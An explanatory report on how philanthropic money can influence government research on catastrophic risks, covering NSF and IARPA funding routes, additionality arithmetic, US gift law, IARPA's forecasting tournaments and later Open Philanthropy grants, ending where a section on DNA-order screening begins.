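# How philanthropic co-funding can steer government R&D on high-risk technologies

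## How governments fund high-risk research and where private money can enter

In philanthropic co-funding of government research, a foundation or individual donor pays for part of a research programme and a public agency pays for the rest. It is one of several ways private funders try to influence what governments study. Some have used it for research on catastrophic risks, such as an engineered pandemic, a nuclear war, an asteroid impact or loss of control over artificial intelligence (AI). Governments pay for most research on these subjects. In the United States, the agencies include the National Science Foundation (NSF), which supports basic research in nearly every field of science and engineering, and the much smaller Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the country's intelligence agencies. In the United Kingdom, they include the government's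 AI Security Institute, which tests advanced AI models and funds research on making them safe.

Foundations have far less money than governments, so a donor who wants to change the direction of public research looks for a point where a modest sum can alter a public decision. That point depends on how the agency chooses projects and whether the law lets it take private money.

### Peer review and the ARPA model

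Most public research agencies allocate money by peer review. An agency publishes a call for proposals, researchers submit projects of their own design, and panels of other scientists rank them. Agency staff then make awards, guided by the rankings, until the budget runs out. According to NSF's *Proposal & Award Policies & Procedures Guide (PAPPG)*, the agency expected to evaluate more than 46,500 proposals in fiscal year 2024 and make more than 12,900 awards, a little over one for every four proposals. In May 2015 the Mathematical Sciences Research Institute in Berkeley organised a workshop for NSF officials and private foundations. *Partnerships*, the published account, reports that NSF had funded 23 per cent of proposals the year before and had declined many that its reviewers rated highly.

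The ARPA model is named after the Advanced Research Projects Agency, now DARPA, which the US Defense Department set up in 1958. IARPA uses the same model for intelligence work. Jason Matheny, who directed IARPA from 2015 to 2018, explains the model in a Statecraft interview, *How to Predict the Future*. The agency hires programme managers, who each pitch a programme built around one hard technical problem. An office director decides whether the pitch goes on to further rounds of review, which Matheny likens to a dissertation defence crossed with a pitch to a venture capitalist. Once the agency approves the programme, the manager, alone or with a small panel, picks several research teams to work in parallel against the same metrics. Teams that fall short lose their funding, usually at a yearly review. In a talk, Matheny (2017) said that managers typically stay no more than five years and control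 several tens of millions of dollars. One of his managers had more than $50 million and spent a quarter of it on testing and evaluation.

The pitch has to answer a list of questions that George Heilmeier, DARPA's director in the mid-1970s, drew up:

- What is the programme trying to do?
- How do people do it today, and where does current practice fall short?
- What is new in the approach, and why should it succeed?
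- Who cares, and what difference would success make?
- What are the risks?
- What will it cost?
- How long will it take, and what midterm and final tests will show whether it is working?

Matheny admires the model but says the list lacks a question about counterfactual impact: "Would this work get done otherwise?" He told Statecraft that programme offices tend not to assess rigorously who else is funding a problem and how likely those funders are to solve it. The questions IARPA added during his time there dealt with adversaries. Managers had to estimate how long a rival state would need to turn the technology into a weapon, and consider whether the United States would regret having developed it if someone stole it.

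ARPA officials do roughly check whether research would happen without them. Matheny says an ARPA shouldn't work on a better phone camera, for example, because industry will produce one anyway. But officials select mainly for difficulty. Matheny puts the acceptable chance of success at probably between 5 and 50 per cent, and says ARPAs tend to pass over important problems that look easy, even when they remain unsolved only because of neglect. He thinks this is a mistake. Donors could fund these problems, since an ARPA will probably leave them alone.

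Under peer review, a donor's money can affect the subject of a call or the number of awards, but the panel still ranks the proposals. In an ARPA, one official on a short-term appointment chooses the problem, the teams and the targets, so a donor could influence a whole programme by funding early research that helps this official make a convincing pitch.

### Six routes for private money

In the United States, according to Matheny, the White House Office of Management and Budget helps set the president's budget request, the appropriations committees of Congress approve the budgets, and each agency then decides how to divide what it receives. He adds that even fairly junior staff at the budget office and on the committees influence decisions worth billions of dollars. IARPA's budget goes through an additional step. Under the U.S. Code's *Responsibilities and authorities of the Director of National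 Intelligence*, the Director, whose office contains IARPA, combines the intelligence agencies' proposals into a single budget and presents it to the president for approval.

Private funders have entered this sequence at almost every step.

| Route | What the donor pays for | Where it acts | Who usually picks the projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed funding | Early research, a prototype, a first group of specialists | Before the agency drafts its request or a manager makes a pitch | The donor |
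| Matching | A share of a programme, if the agency pays a share too | When the agency divides its appropriation among programmes | The agency, sometimes with the donor |
| Earmarked gift | A named subject or programme inside the agency | After Congress has voted the agency's money | The agency |
| Pooled fund | Part of a shared fund with one call for proposals | When the agency commits its share, and again at selection | A common selection process |
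| Follow-on funding | The continuation or use of finished public research | After the public programme has ended | The donor |
| Paying for staff | The time of people who work inside an agency | At whichever step those people work on | Agency officials, with the staff's advice |

Cynthia Atherton, who ran the science programme at the Heising-Simons Foundation, described an example of seed funding at the MSRI workshop. Private foundations, including hers, paid for the first prototype of the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument, a device for studying the expansion of the universe, and the US Department of Energy was providing the long-term support. By contrast, Fleming Crim, the NSF assistant director for mathematical and physical sciences, told the same meeting that NSF would not agree in advance to sustain a project because a foundation had started it. The researchers would have to win an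 open competition. Seed money can therefore strengthen a proposal to a peer-review agency, but it does not guarantee funding.

Matching brings the donor closer to the agency's own decisions. In 2009 NSF and the Bill and Melinda Gates Foundation announced Basic Research to Enable Agricultural Development (BREAD), a programme on the problems of small farmers in developing countries. Each would contribute $24 million over five years. The collaboration began after Machi Dilworth, an NSF division director, heard in 2007 that a former colleague was joining the foundation and telephoned him. Another NSF official, Jane Silverthorne, then had to write a grant proposal to the foundation "just like anybody else", and a Gates programme officer helped her sharpen it. The foundation had most of its influence at this stage, when the programme's purpose was being settled. NSF then ran the programme, and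 its panels reviewed the proposals. The foundation's money also reached researchers abroad, whom NSF cannot normally fund. When a panel liked a proposal that was too applied for NSF, officials asked the applicant whether the foundation might get in touch. Nobody refused, and Silverthorne thought these informal referrals had worked almost as well as the programme itself.

A donor is less able to improve a particular applicant's chances by promising to top up the grant. NSF forbids researchers to list outside contributions in a proposal's budget, partly because scientists had complained that the agency was choosing "the highest bidder rather than the best science". Applicants may mention such support elsewhere in the proposal, where it is not binding.

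Pooled funds spread the cost and risk among several donors. In September 2025 the Federation of American Scientists, a policy organisation in Washington, brought leaders from 27 philanthropic organisations together with NSF staff. According to the Federation's *Philanthropy Partnerships Summit Report*, participants liked pooling money for projects chosen through NSF's calls and reviews, but saw that it required early agreement on governance and more staff time than small foundations can spare. Some said that their boards hesitate to join a programme when nobody can guarantee the federal share beyond the current budget.

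The template in NSF's *Memorandum of Intent* (2026) commits neither side to spend anything, and either may leave with 90 days' notice. A later management plan sets out the funding, each side's role, and how involved the partner wants to be with proposals and grantees. The partner's staff may see confidential proposals if they accept the same conflict-of-interest rules as NSF's reviewers. NSF says signing a memorandum generally takes less than a month, but people at the 2025 summit who had negotiated similar agreements said those took several months.

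Follow-on funding requires no agreement with the agency. A foundation can hire or support the researchers once the public programme ends, as foundations did after IARPA's forecasting tournaments. Such funding comes too late to affect the original public decision, though it may affect whether anyone uses the results.

### Additionality

A donor can carry out any of these plans successfully and leave public spending exactly as it was. Additionality is the difference between what happened with the private money and what would have happened without it. For public spending on a given subject, it has a simple formula:

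extra public money per private dollar = (G1 − G0) / P

P is the private gift. G1 is the agency's own spending on the subject with the gift, excluding the gift itself, and G0 is what the agency would have spent without it. A positive result means the gift has crowded public money in, and a negative result means it has crowded public money out.

Suppose an agency plans to spend $20 million on methods for detecting engineered viruses, and a foundation gives $5 million for the same work. The agency might respond in three ways.

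| Agency's response | G1 | (G1 − G0) / P | Change in total spending on the subject | "Leverage" (G1 / P) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds $4 million of its own | $24 million | +0.8 | +$9 million | 4.8 |
| Changes nothing | $20 million | 0 | +$5 million | 4.0 |
| Moves $3 million to other subjects | $17 million | −0.6 | +$2 million | 3.4 |

If the result is zero, the subject still gains the full $5 million, which is enough for a donor who only wanted more research but not for one who wanted to steer the government. At −1, the agency withdraws a dollar of its own for every dollar it receives, so the donor has in effect paid for whatever the agency did with the money it saved. This is possible because of what economists call fungibility, meaning that the recipient can move its own money elsewhere when a donor covers something it would have funded anyway.

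The last column shows leverage, the figure funders like to quote, which is public money divided by private money. In this example it looks high whether the agency raises or cuts its spending. Leverage exceeds the true ratio by G0 / P, which is 4.0 in every row, so the two figures agree only when the agency would otherwise have spent nothing. The larger the existing public programme, the better the leverage looks, even if the donor had no effect on the programme.

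A claim from the MSRI workshop is a real example of this. Richard Karp, director of the Simons Institute for the Theory of Computing, said that his institute achieved leverage of at least four to one, comparing the funding its visitors bring with what the institute gives them. Visitors often bring sabbatical pay from their universities. Presumably many of them would have drawn that pay wherever they spent the year, in which case it belongs in G0. Universities pay here instead of a government agency, but the arithmetic is the same.

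For BREAD, the ratio also depends on how broadly the subject is defined. Silverthorne said that most money for agricultural development went to specific, immediate problems and that innovative basic research for small farmers was scarce. If NSF would have spent almost nothing on such research, G0 is near zero and its $24 million gives a ratio close to 1. If the subject is plant science in general, NSF may have moved money from one part of the field to another, and the ratio could be zero. Both answers can be right, but a donor who cares about small farmers should prefer the narrower definition. The leverage figure does not settle the question, and either funder could claim the leverage. NSF made the first telephone call and could just as well say that it levered $24 million out of the Gates Foundation.

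Nobody can observe G0, but budgets and officials' plans from before the gift give some idea of it, as do similar subjects that received no private money. Economists have also tried to estimate it across large numbers of grants. The estimate is hardest when the public budget is in doubt. FASEB's *Washington Update*, a newsletter from a federation of biology societies, describes an NSF pilot that began amid uncertainty about the agency's future budget. NSF had awarded 1,000 graduate fellowships and given honourable mentions to a record 3,000 other applicants, and it asked companies, foundations and state governments to sponsor fellowships for the second group. The sponsors' money would clearly add to public funding that year, but part of it would replace public funding if Congress or the agency later treated private sponsorship as a reason to keep the public number at 1,000.

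### Which agencies may accept a gift

In several of the routes, the money never enters the agency's accounts. A foundation needs no permission from Congress to fund a scientist who also holds a public grant, or to pay for a prototype that it hopes an agency will take up. By contrast, GAO's *Gifts of Goods and Services to the Government* (2002), a letter from the office that audits federal spending for Congress, states that an agency generally may not accept gifts of goods or services for its own use without statutory authority. The rule is meant to stop agencies from exceeding the amount that Congress has given them, and lawyers call a breach of it an augmentation of the appropriation.

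GAO has applied the principle even to very small sums. In *Authority to Accept Cash Donations or Contributions* (1937), it refused to approve the deposit of $60 that a local sponsor had contributed to a public works project in Louisiana, because no law authorised the government to accept the money. Federal law also bars officials from accepting voluntary services except in emergencies, unless a statute allows it. Private contributions to a federal employee's salary are likewise improper without a statute, according to Graduate School USA's *How to Analyze Miscellaneous Receipts and Gifts in Federal Appropriations*. If a gift creates future obligations, an agency that accepts it without approval from Congress may break the law against spending in excess of appropriations. A donor therefore cannot safely make a gift conditional on the agency spending more next year, although that promise would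 secure additionality.

Congress has granted many exceptions, known as gift authority. The Department of Commerce, for instance, may accept gifts that aid its work. According to GAO's *Review of Federal Agencies' Gift Funds* (1980), 41 agencies took in about $21.6 million classed as gifts in fiscal year 1979, including travel reimbursements and speaking fees.

NSF can also accept gifts, but under the U.S. Code's *General authority of Foundation*, it may use donated funds only if the donor requires nothing more than that they serve one or more of NSF's general purposes. Congress added an exception in 2007 for prize competitions in basic research. Read strictly, the restriction rules out most earmarks and makes donations highly fungible. Yet NSF took $24 million from the Gates Foundation for a programme on a named subject. This may have been lawful because NSF officials defined the programme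 themselves, within the agency's general purposes, before the money arrived, but the workshop account does not give the legal reasoning. NSF's lawyers told the 2015 meeting that they could usually find a lawful arrangement if partners consulted them early. The same statute lets NSF use unpaid personnel, which many agencies cannot do.

British departments are subject to a milder form of the same principle. Parliament approves their spending and the kinds of income they may keep, and other receipts generally go to the Exchequer. But a department can usually accept a donation without a specific statute, and it accounts for the money under Treasury rules. These rules apply to the AI Security Institute because it is part of a government department.

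It is unclear from the public record whether IARPA can accept private gifts. The U.S. Code provisions on the Director of National Intelligence's budget, staffing and purchasing powers contain no general authority to accept them. They let the Director take part in fundraising events, but only for charities that support intelligence employees and their families. They also let the Director use the "acquisition and appropriations authorities" of the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), which can accept gifts. It is doubtful whether that phrase covers gifts, and even if it does, a donor would gain little. Under the U.S. Code's *Gifts, devises, and bequests*, the CIA may use gifts for artistic display, staff welfare and similar purposes, but never for operations.

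A recent law also suggests that the Director has no general power to accept research money from foundations. In December 2024 Congress allowed the National Intelligence University, which answers to the same Director, to accept research grants that foundations award competitively, under the U.S. Code's *National Intelligence University acceptance of grants*. Congress would have had little need for that provision if the Director could already take such money, although it does sometimes legislate twice for the same thing, and the provision does not mention IARPA. Another statute may give IARPA the power, but until one is identified, a foundation interested in IARPA's subjects can count only on routes that keep its money outside the agency, chiefly seed funding before a programme begins and follow-on funding after it ends.

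## IARPA's forecasting tournaments and the foundations that followed

From 2011 to 2015 IARPA ran a competition to find better ways of predicting world events. A team led by Philip Tetlock, a psychologist at the University of Pennsylvania, won it. In 2016 a foundation began paying for Tetlock's next projects, and it needed nothing from IARPA to do so. But years before that funding began, Jason Matheny, who championed forecasting research inside IARPA, had joined the government to get more money to researchers on catastrophic risk. Foundations later wanted forecasts on the same subject.

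### What IARPA does and when it works in secret

The US government set up IARPA in 2007 within the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the country's intelligence agencies (18 by Matheny's count). IARPA works for these agencies but does not run operations or deploy technology, according to its *About Us*. It pays universities, companies and other institutions for research and passes on the results. IARPA's *History* counts about 90 programmes, on subjects from quantum computing and speech recognition to cognitive psychology. Matheny told Statecraft that IARPA has had more room than the other ARPAs to study human judgement, because people still make most of the decisions that intelligence informs.

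Many of the programmes are public. Before each one starts, officials weigh the benefits and drawbacks of secrecy in a procedure called research technology protection. They ask where the people who could solve the problem work. If they work at universities, most lack security clearances and could not join a secret programme. Officials also ask whether the problem needs a crowd of participants or would suit a public prize. Matheny recalled thinking that some problems would be much better kept secret, until the analysis showed that secrecy would bring little benefit and make them impossible to solve, while for other problems the analysis favoured secrecy.

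IARPA's forecasting tournament needed thousands of volunteers, so it could hardly have been secret. Because it was open, foundations could read the results and knew whom to fund.

### Matheny's route into government and the questions he added

Matheny started in global health, working on malaria, tuberculosis and HIV. In his 2017 talk, he dates his change of direction to 2002, when scientists first built a virus from its chemical constituents and he began to worry that someone would do the same with smallpox. He moved to defences against engineered pathogens, and then to the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research group led by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that studied threats to human survival. He decided that others were better at the research than he was. By his own account, he went into government because he asked himself, "How could I deliver more funding to people who were smarter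 than me?"

He joined IARPA in 2009 as a programme manager and became director in 2015. Two years later he said that the agency had built up a large budget for reducing catastrophic risks. It had also led White House groups on the long-term effects of AI and biotechnology. Eaves (2017), introducing an interview with him in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, noted that IARPA had recently increased its spending on biotechnology research. The three fields that worried him most were biotechnology, cyber technology and AI.

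The questions about adversaries that IARPA added to the Heilmeier list during his time there went beyond how fast a rival state could make a weapon of the technology and whether the United States would regret its theft. Managers also had to answer these:

- How long would a terrorist group need to make a weapon of the technology, with the resources Al Qaeda had in the 2000s?
- How much of the American lead would survive once a competitor followed?
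- How might foreign intelligence services misread the programme, and how could IARPA make that less likely?
- Can researchers develop defences first, or at least at the same time as anything offensive?
- Can they design the technology so that it is harder to steal, copy or mass-produce?
- What could a red team, a group assigned to think like the enemy, do to help answer these questions, and whose judgement would the manager respect?

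Matheny argues that secrecy fails more often than people who work behind guards and locked doors expect. He would put the chance of a highly classified technology being stolen at 10 per cent or more. Publicity has a different risk, because a rival that hears of a programme may take it for a new weapon and respond by developing one too. He doubts that anyone at DARPA asked how an authoritarian state would use the Internet.

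Red-teaming is the weak point. IARPA pays independent research centres to test whether its programmes meet their targets, but Matheny says ARPAs rarely ask those centres to play the adversary, and managers have little desire to see their own investments broken. He also does not name a programme that the new questions stopped or reshaped, so their effect on IARPA's choices is hard to judge. The questions do show how far an appointed official can change an agency's procedures, which a foundation would have struggled to do with a grant.

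### The forecasting tournament

Tetlock's earlier research identified the problem that IARPA took up. Between 1984 and 2003 he collected about 28,000 predictions on politics and economics from 284 experts, including officials, professors and journalists. Many of the experts were only slightly more accurate than chance, and they were usually less accurate than simple formulas that extrapolated from the past. Those with the biggest media profiles tended to do worse than their lesser-known colleagues.

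Tetlock published these results in 2005 as *Expert Political Judgment*. They alarmed people in US intelligence, according to *University of Pennsylvania — Philip Tetlock on Forecasting*, which explains a later gift to Tetlock from Open Philanthropy, a large US funder of work on catastrophic risks. Matheny read the book too. He reasoned that the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan had cost trillions of dollars, so even a percentage point of extra accuracy in such judgements would be worth tens of billions, and that almost nobody was paying for research on how to get it.

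IARPA responded with the Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE) programme. IARPA's *Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE)* gives the programme's official aims as finding better ways to get probability estimates from many people, combine them mathematically and present the result. Matheny's superiors were not convinced that any particular method would work. The agency set up a contest in which methods could compete on the same questions, instead of trying to pick one in advance.

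Five research teams took part, each recruiting its own forecasters. *Improving Geopolitical Risk Assessments*, a chapter by members of the winning team, describes four tournaments over four years, with questions on pandemics, changes of leadership, negotiations and economic shifts. One question, released in September 2011, was who would be inaugurated as president of Russia in 2012. According to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, most questions concerned events more than a month but less than a year away, and IARPA wanted questions for which a reasonable forecast would fall between 10 and 90 per cent.

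Participants answered about 100 questions a year. Every day the teams sent their forecasts to an independent evaluator, who scored them once the outcomes were known. A control group answered the questions too, and the evaluator used the plain average of its forecasts as the benchmark. *The Aggregative Contingent Estimation Program*, a US government case study, gives the target as an improvement of more than 50 per cent over the state of the art.

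### How the Brier score works

The evaluator used the Brier score, which Glenn Brier devised in 1950 to judge weather forecasts. For each possible outcome, it takes the difference between the forecast probability and what happened (1 if the outcome occurred, 0 if it did not), squares it, and adds up the squares:

Brier score = Σ (forecast probability − outcome)²

A score of zero is perfect and 2 is the worst possible. One question in the tournament was whether a violent incident in the South China Sea would kill at least one person in 2013. A forecaster who gives this a 70 per cent chance also gives a 30 per cent chance to no such incident. The score is (0.7 − 1)² + (0.3 − 0)² = 0.18 if the incident happens and (0.7 − 0)² + (0.3 − 1)² = 0.98 if it does not.

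| Forecast that the incident happens | Score if it happens | Score if it does not | Expected score if the true chance is 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 70% | 0.18 | 0.98 | 0.42 |
| 90% | 0.02 | 1.62 | 0.50 |
| 100% | 0.00 | 2.00 | 0.60 |

The last column shows why researchers like this score. If the true chance is q and the forecaster states p, the expected score is 2[q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²], which is lowest when p equals q. Forecasters therefore do best by stating what they believe. Someone who says 90 per cent when the true chance is 70 will score very well on most questions, but over many questions will do no better than someone who always says 50.

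A claim that one team was 60 per cent more accurate than another means its average Brier score was 60 per cent lower. If the control group averaged 0.40, for instance, the team averaged 0.16.

### Why Tetlock's team won

Tetlock's team, the Good Judgment Project, beat the control group by 60 per cent in the first year and 78 per cent in the second. Open Philanthropy takes these figures from *Superforecasting*, Tetlock and Dan Gardner's book about the project. The government case study puts the margin at about 70 per cent after two years, more than the four other teams' combined improvements. *Superforecasting* puts the team's margins over those rivals at 30 to 70 per cent.

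The benchmark was an average of many people's forecasts, so these gains were in addition to the well-known benefit of averaging. Matheny explains that benefit by treating each judgement as the truth plus a random error and a systematic bias. Averaging many judgements tends to cancel the random errors, and it also cancels some of the bias if people rely on different information and ways of thinking.

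The Good Judgment Project's algorithms gave more weight to people who had been accurate before, then pushed the combined forecast towards 0 or 100 per cent, so that an average of 70 per cent might become 90. This second step, called extremising, is meant to correct an average that is too cautious because each person sees only part of the evidence and hedges accordingly. As the table shows, moving from 70 to 90 per cent improves the score from 0.18 to 0.02 if the event happens but worsens it from 0.98 to 1.62 if it does not, so extremising helps only if the crowd really is too cautious.

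The project also ran randomised trials on its own volunteers. An hour of online training, which covered topics such as how often similar events had happened before, improved individual accuracy by about 10 per cent. People who shared information in teams of 12 to 15 made fewer errors than people who worked alone.

After the first year the project took the most accurate 2 per cent of its forecasters, called them superforecasters, and put them in teams. They then pulled further ahead of the people who had just missed the cut, whereas they should have slipped back towards the average if their earlier results had been luck. This is good evidence of lasting skill, but part of the growing lead probably came from their new teammates, because the comparison group was not put in teams of top forecasters.

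The other teams had trouble finding and keeping volunteers for work that took about an hour a week. Many of Good Judgment's volunteers spent dozens of hours a week for a couple of hundred dollars a year in gift cards, and about 60 per cent had graduate degrees. An intelligence agency that copied only Good Judgment's algorithm would not get its volunteers.

### The comparison with intelligence analysts

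The best-known claim about the tournament is that its top forecasters, using public information, beat intelligence analysts with access to classified information by 30 per cent. It originated in a November 2013 *Washington Post* column by David Ignatius, who cited an unnamed participant. Open Philanthropy made a similar claim in 2016, listing analysts with classified data among the tournament entrants that Good Judgment "easily outperformed".

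Analysts made their forecasts separately from the five teams, on an internal platform called the Intelligence Community Prediction Market. Participants traded contracts on future events, and the price of a contract served as the probability. Seth Goldstein, an IARPA programme manager, and colleagues later compared this market with Good Judgment on 139 questions that ran from autumn 2013 to early summer 2014. Good Judgment's best method was 34.7 per cent more accurate than the market, according to Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, both of Good Judgment Inc., the company that grew out of the project. The average scores were about 0.15 for Good Judgment and 0.23 for the market, where lower scores are better.

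That result compares two ways of combining forecasts as well as two groups of people. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (technicalities, Misha_Yagudin and Arb, 2022), a review by the research consultancy Arb, tries to separate the two effects. When Good Judgment's volunteers traded on their own prediction market, they did about as well as the analysts did on theirs. The plain average of the volunteers' forecasts was notably worse than the analysts' market. Much of the volunteers' advantage therefore seems to have come from the weighting and extremising. Goldstein's team had also chosen the winning method after seeing how all the methods performed, though several others came within 2 per cent of it.

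The comparison does not isolate superforecasters either, because the winning method drew on thousands of ordinary volunteers along with a few dozen superforecasters. At first, technicalities and colleagues credited the superforecasters with the win, but they corrected this after readers objected. The following year, a market made up only of superforecasters did about as well as that method, but Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler say their company has no direct comparison between such a market and the analysts' market.

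It is also unclear how well the market represented the analysts' expertise. Analysts specialise, but they chose which questions to answer. One reader of the review pointed out that a specialist on the Horn of Africa might have been guessing at the price of the rouble for fun. The market apparently had few trades, which makes prices less reliable.

So the tournament showed that Good Judgment's methods beat simple averaging, the rival teams and a thinly traded prediction market, but not that amateurs know more than analysts. This may be the more useful result for an intelligence agency, since it suggests that the agency could get much of the gain by combining its own analysts' forecasts better. Open Philanthropy, which had repeated the stronger claim in 2016, also paid for the Arb review that corrected it.

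### The private money

The Good Judgment Project ended in mid-2015. That December, Tetlock used Twitter to describe his idea for an Alpha Pundit Challenge, which would turn prominent commentators' vague predictions into explicit probabilities. Open Philanthropy's staff contacted him to ask about his funding, and the foundation granted him $500,000 in March 2016.

Tetlock had two projects in mind for the grant, the pundit challenge and a series of tournaments in which opponents on a divisive issue, such as US health-care reform, would write and answer forecasting questions about it. He hoped to make debates less polarised. The foundation let him spend the money on any of his forecasting work. It called the grant a one-off outside its existing focus areas, and catastrophic risk was not the reason for it. Its staff recorded a 50 per cent chance that the pundit project, or something like it,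 would convert at least five more predictions by the end of the year.

They also acknowledged that the grant might replace money from elsewhere, since Tetlock already had $200,000 from another funder and was talking to more. They expected that it would at least let him move faster and perhaps more ambitiously. The danger was that one private donor would displace another, because IARPA's tournament was over and the grant did not require any government spending.

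The subjects changed with later grants. Open Philanthropy lists three to Good Judgment Inc.:

| Subject of the forecasts | Amount |
|---|---|
| COVID-19 | $75,500 |
| Power-seeking AI, meaning AI systems that gain power against human wishes | $231,000 |
| H5N1 bird flu | $150,000 |

Together they total $456,500, slightly less than the single grant to Tetlock. Here the donor was paying for forecasts on subjects it had its own reasons to care about.

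Open Philanthropy also supported the forecasting platform Metaculus and the Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock co-founded. In 2022 the institute ran a tournament in which superforecasters and subject specialists estimated the chance of human extinction by 2100. Open Philanthropy also gave a grant to ARLIS, a University of Maryland laboratory that does research for the intelligence and security agencies. This allowed the foundation to fund an organization close to the government's analysts without the money passing through an agency's accounts.

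In February 2024 Open Philanthropy made forecasting a separate programme. Tereick (2024) announced in *New Grantmaking Program* that its two staff would fund research, accurate forecasts on questions that might affect important decisions, and efforts to get decision-makers to use those forecasts. The programme could also support work on global health, but it was part of the foundation's catastrophic-risk portfolio and most closely connected to that work. In 2025, when Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving, its website still listed forecasting among its catastrophic-risk programmes.

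The new questions are much harder to check than IARPA's. ACE could score its forecasts because most of the events were less than a year away, and a forecast about bird flu next winter can be scored the same way. But no one can calculate a Brier score for extinction by 2100 until the century ends, and no one could calculate it after an extinction. Success on short-range questions gives some reason to trust the same people on long-range ones, but the tournament did not test whether their skill extends that far.

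### Who steered whom

The state paid for four years of tournaments to develop and test the method, and foundations then chose to apply it to catastrophic risks. The public programme therefore shaped private giving. Open Philanthropy based its case for the 2016 grant largely on Tetlock's record, and the most impressive part of that record was his success in ACE.

There is little sign that philanthropy influenced IARPA in turn. IARPA had decided to fund forecasting before Open Philanthropy gave Tetlock anything. IARPA traces several later programmes to ACE, including CREATE, on structured argument methods for analysts, and HFC, on combining human and machine forecasts. In the additionality formula, G1 and G0 look about equal, so the ratio of extra public money to private money is roughly zero. The private grants may still have been worthwhile, because they paid for forecasts on AI and pandemics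 that the foundation wanted and that might not otherwise have existed.

The state's method and the foundations' questions were not entirely separate contributions, because IARPA was interested in epidemics without a donor's prompting. ACE included questions about pandemics from the start, and a team in another IARPA forecasting programme, Open Source Indicators, was the first to notify US health officials of the 2014–2016 Ebola outbreak in West Africa.

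Matheny's career is the best argument that outside concerns steered the agency. He came from a research group devoted to catastrophic risk, wanted public money for the subject, and rose to run an agency that funded it. But ACE might well have happened without him, since Tetlock's findings had alarmed other officials and the intelligence agencies already had a prediction market when the programme began. His influence is easier to see in the review questions and the budget for catastrophic risks. In either case, it came through his decisions as an official and involved no private gift.

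### Why the agencies stopped using it

Matheny told Statecraft that a crowd-forecasting effort started at IARPA ran from about 2009 to 2019 and that thousands of analysts across the intelligence agencies used it. An analyst working on Kashmir could watch the estimated chance of conflict rise or fall over a month and read the reasoning of colleagues who disagreed. By the time of the interview, he knew of nothing like it in US intelligence.

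Matheny blames a lack of protection from senior officials. The system's strongest supporters were analysts with hard questions to answer, while their managers had little reason to keep it going. He says such an effort will fade without a senior patron and a dedicated budget. He also mentions the economist Robin Hanson's more cynical explanation, that leaders care more about status than accuracy and that a crowd that outperforms them threatens their status. Matheny's own, gentler explanation is that nobody enjoys having their work graded.

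There were also practical obstacles. *The Aggregative Contingent Estimation Program* reports that analysts seldom learn to think in numbers and may be reluctant to give forecasts that someone can score, though anonymity helped. Prediction markets need many traders, and a classified network limits who can trade. Good Judgment's surveys partly avoided this problem because an algorithm can combine a modest number of answers without any trading.

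Matheny says that IARPA's effort prompted Cosmic Bazaar, a forecasting platform for the UK intelligence community that includes crowd judgements and is popular with analysts. He would like the US National Security Council to have something similar, so that overworked officials could ask about the likely consequences of a particular course of action.

On this account, the American system lacked a modest budget that managers could not take away. A foundation could easily have afforded one, but it is doubtful whether IARPA's parent office may legally accept such a gift, and even a lawful gift would not have supplied the senior patron. Foundations instead funded forecasting outside the government, where they could choose the questions but could not make officials read the forecasts.

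Matheny describes managers who were losing interest in the tool, and he does not mention outside money. Private funding could conceivably have crowded out public funding by making it easier for the agencies to drop the subject, but nothing in his account supports this.

### IARPA in 2026

ODNI, IARPA's parent office, has since shrunk sharply. In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, announced a plan called ODNI 2.0, which would cut the office's budget by more than $700 million a year, according to PBS's *Gabbard announces 40% cut to workforce at key U.S. intelligence office*. More than 500 employees had already left since she took office. MeriTalk's *Acting DNI Pulte Says ODNI Completes 4th Round of Layoffs* reports that the plan also broke up the work of the National Counterproliferation and Biosecurity Center and moved its core functions elsewhere in ODNI.

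Gabbard's temporary successor, Bill Pulte, went further in late July 2026, announcing a 30 per cent staff reduction and a fifth, "near final" round of dismissals hours before a Senate vote on the permanent nominee, Jay Clayton (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Pulte announces 30% ODNI staff reduction hours before Clayton vote*). Tom Cotton, the chairman of the Senate intelligence committee, has proposed limiting the office to 650 full-time staff; it used to have between 1,600 and 2,000. Clayton became Director, and in October he also received the White House's AI portfolio (DiMolfetta, 2026, *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*).

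IARPA has kept starting programmes, with more emphasis on industry and quick delivery. In April 2026 it released five AI programmes that aim to extract useful information from sources such as satellite imagery, circuit designs and online video. In the announcement (IARPA, 2026), its director, Russell Miller, said he wanted the agency to be the "front door" for the intelligence agencies' emerging technology needs. *IARPA Launches Solutions Marketplace to Streamline Industry Engagement* (Edwards, 2026) reports that IARPA launched an online marketplace in July to connect companies with those agencies. With these priorities, IARPA seems less likely to start a four-year experiment on human judgement, although its programme managers change often and its interests could change with them.

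Congress may give IARPA some work on catastrophic risk anyway. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) describes a bill that would require IARPA to study how the intelligence agencies' own use of AI could contribute to inadvertent escalation, in which a conflict grows without anyone intending it. IARPA would also have to study what may go wrong when hostile AI systems interact with American ones. Legislators would set these questions themselves, with no donor involved.

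The same bill would bar people with security clearances from prediction markets on subjects where their work gives them inside information. The committee wants an exception for authorised intelligence activities, which would allow a future director to set up an internal forecasting platform. In 2024 Congress allowed the National Intelligence University to accept research grants from foundations. The bill would transfer the university to the National Defense University, and the Director's office would lose the only institution under it with a clear legal power to accept such grants.

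## From an IARPA programme to a privately funded standard for screening DNA orders

Another IARPA programme, Fun GCAT (Functional Genomic and Computational Assessment of Threats), ran from 2017 to 2022 and produced software that recognises dangerous DNA sequences. Non-profit groups later offered similar software to DNA companies free of charge. They had started work while Fun GCAT was still running and built their tools largely without its results, so this is not a clear second case of private funders picking up where the government stopped.

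### Why companies check orders and customers

Biologists who need a stretch of DNA often send its sequence to a company, which builds the molecule chemically and ships it. The service speeds up work on vaccines and much else, but someone could also use it to obtain genetic material from a dangerous pathogen.

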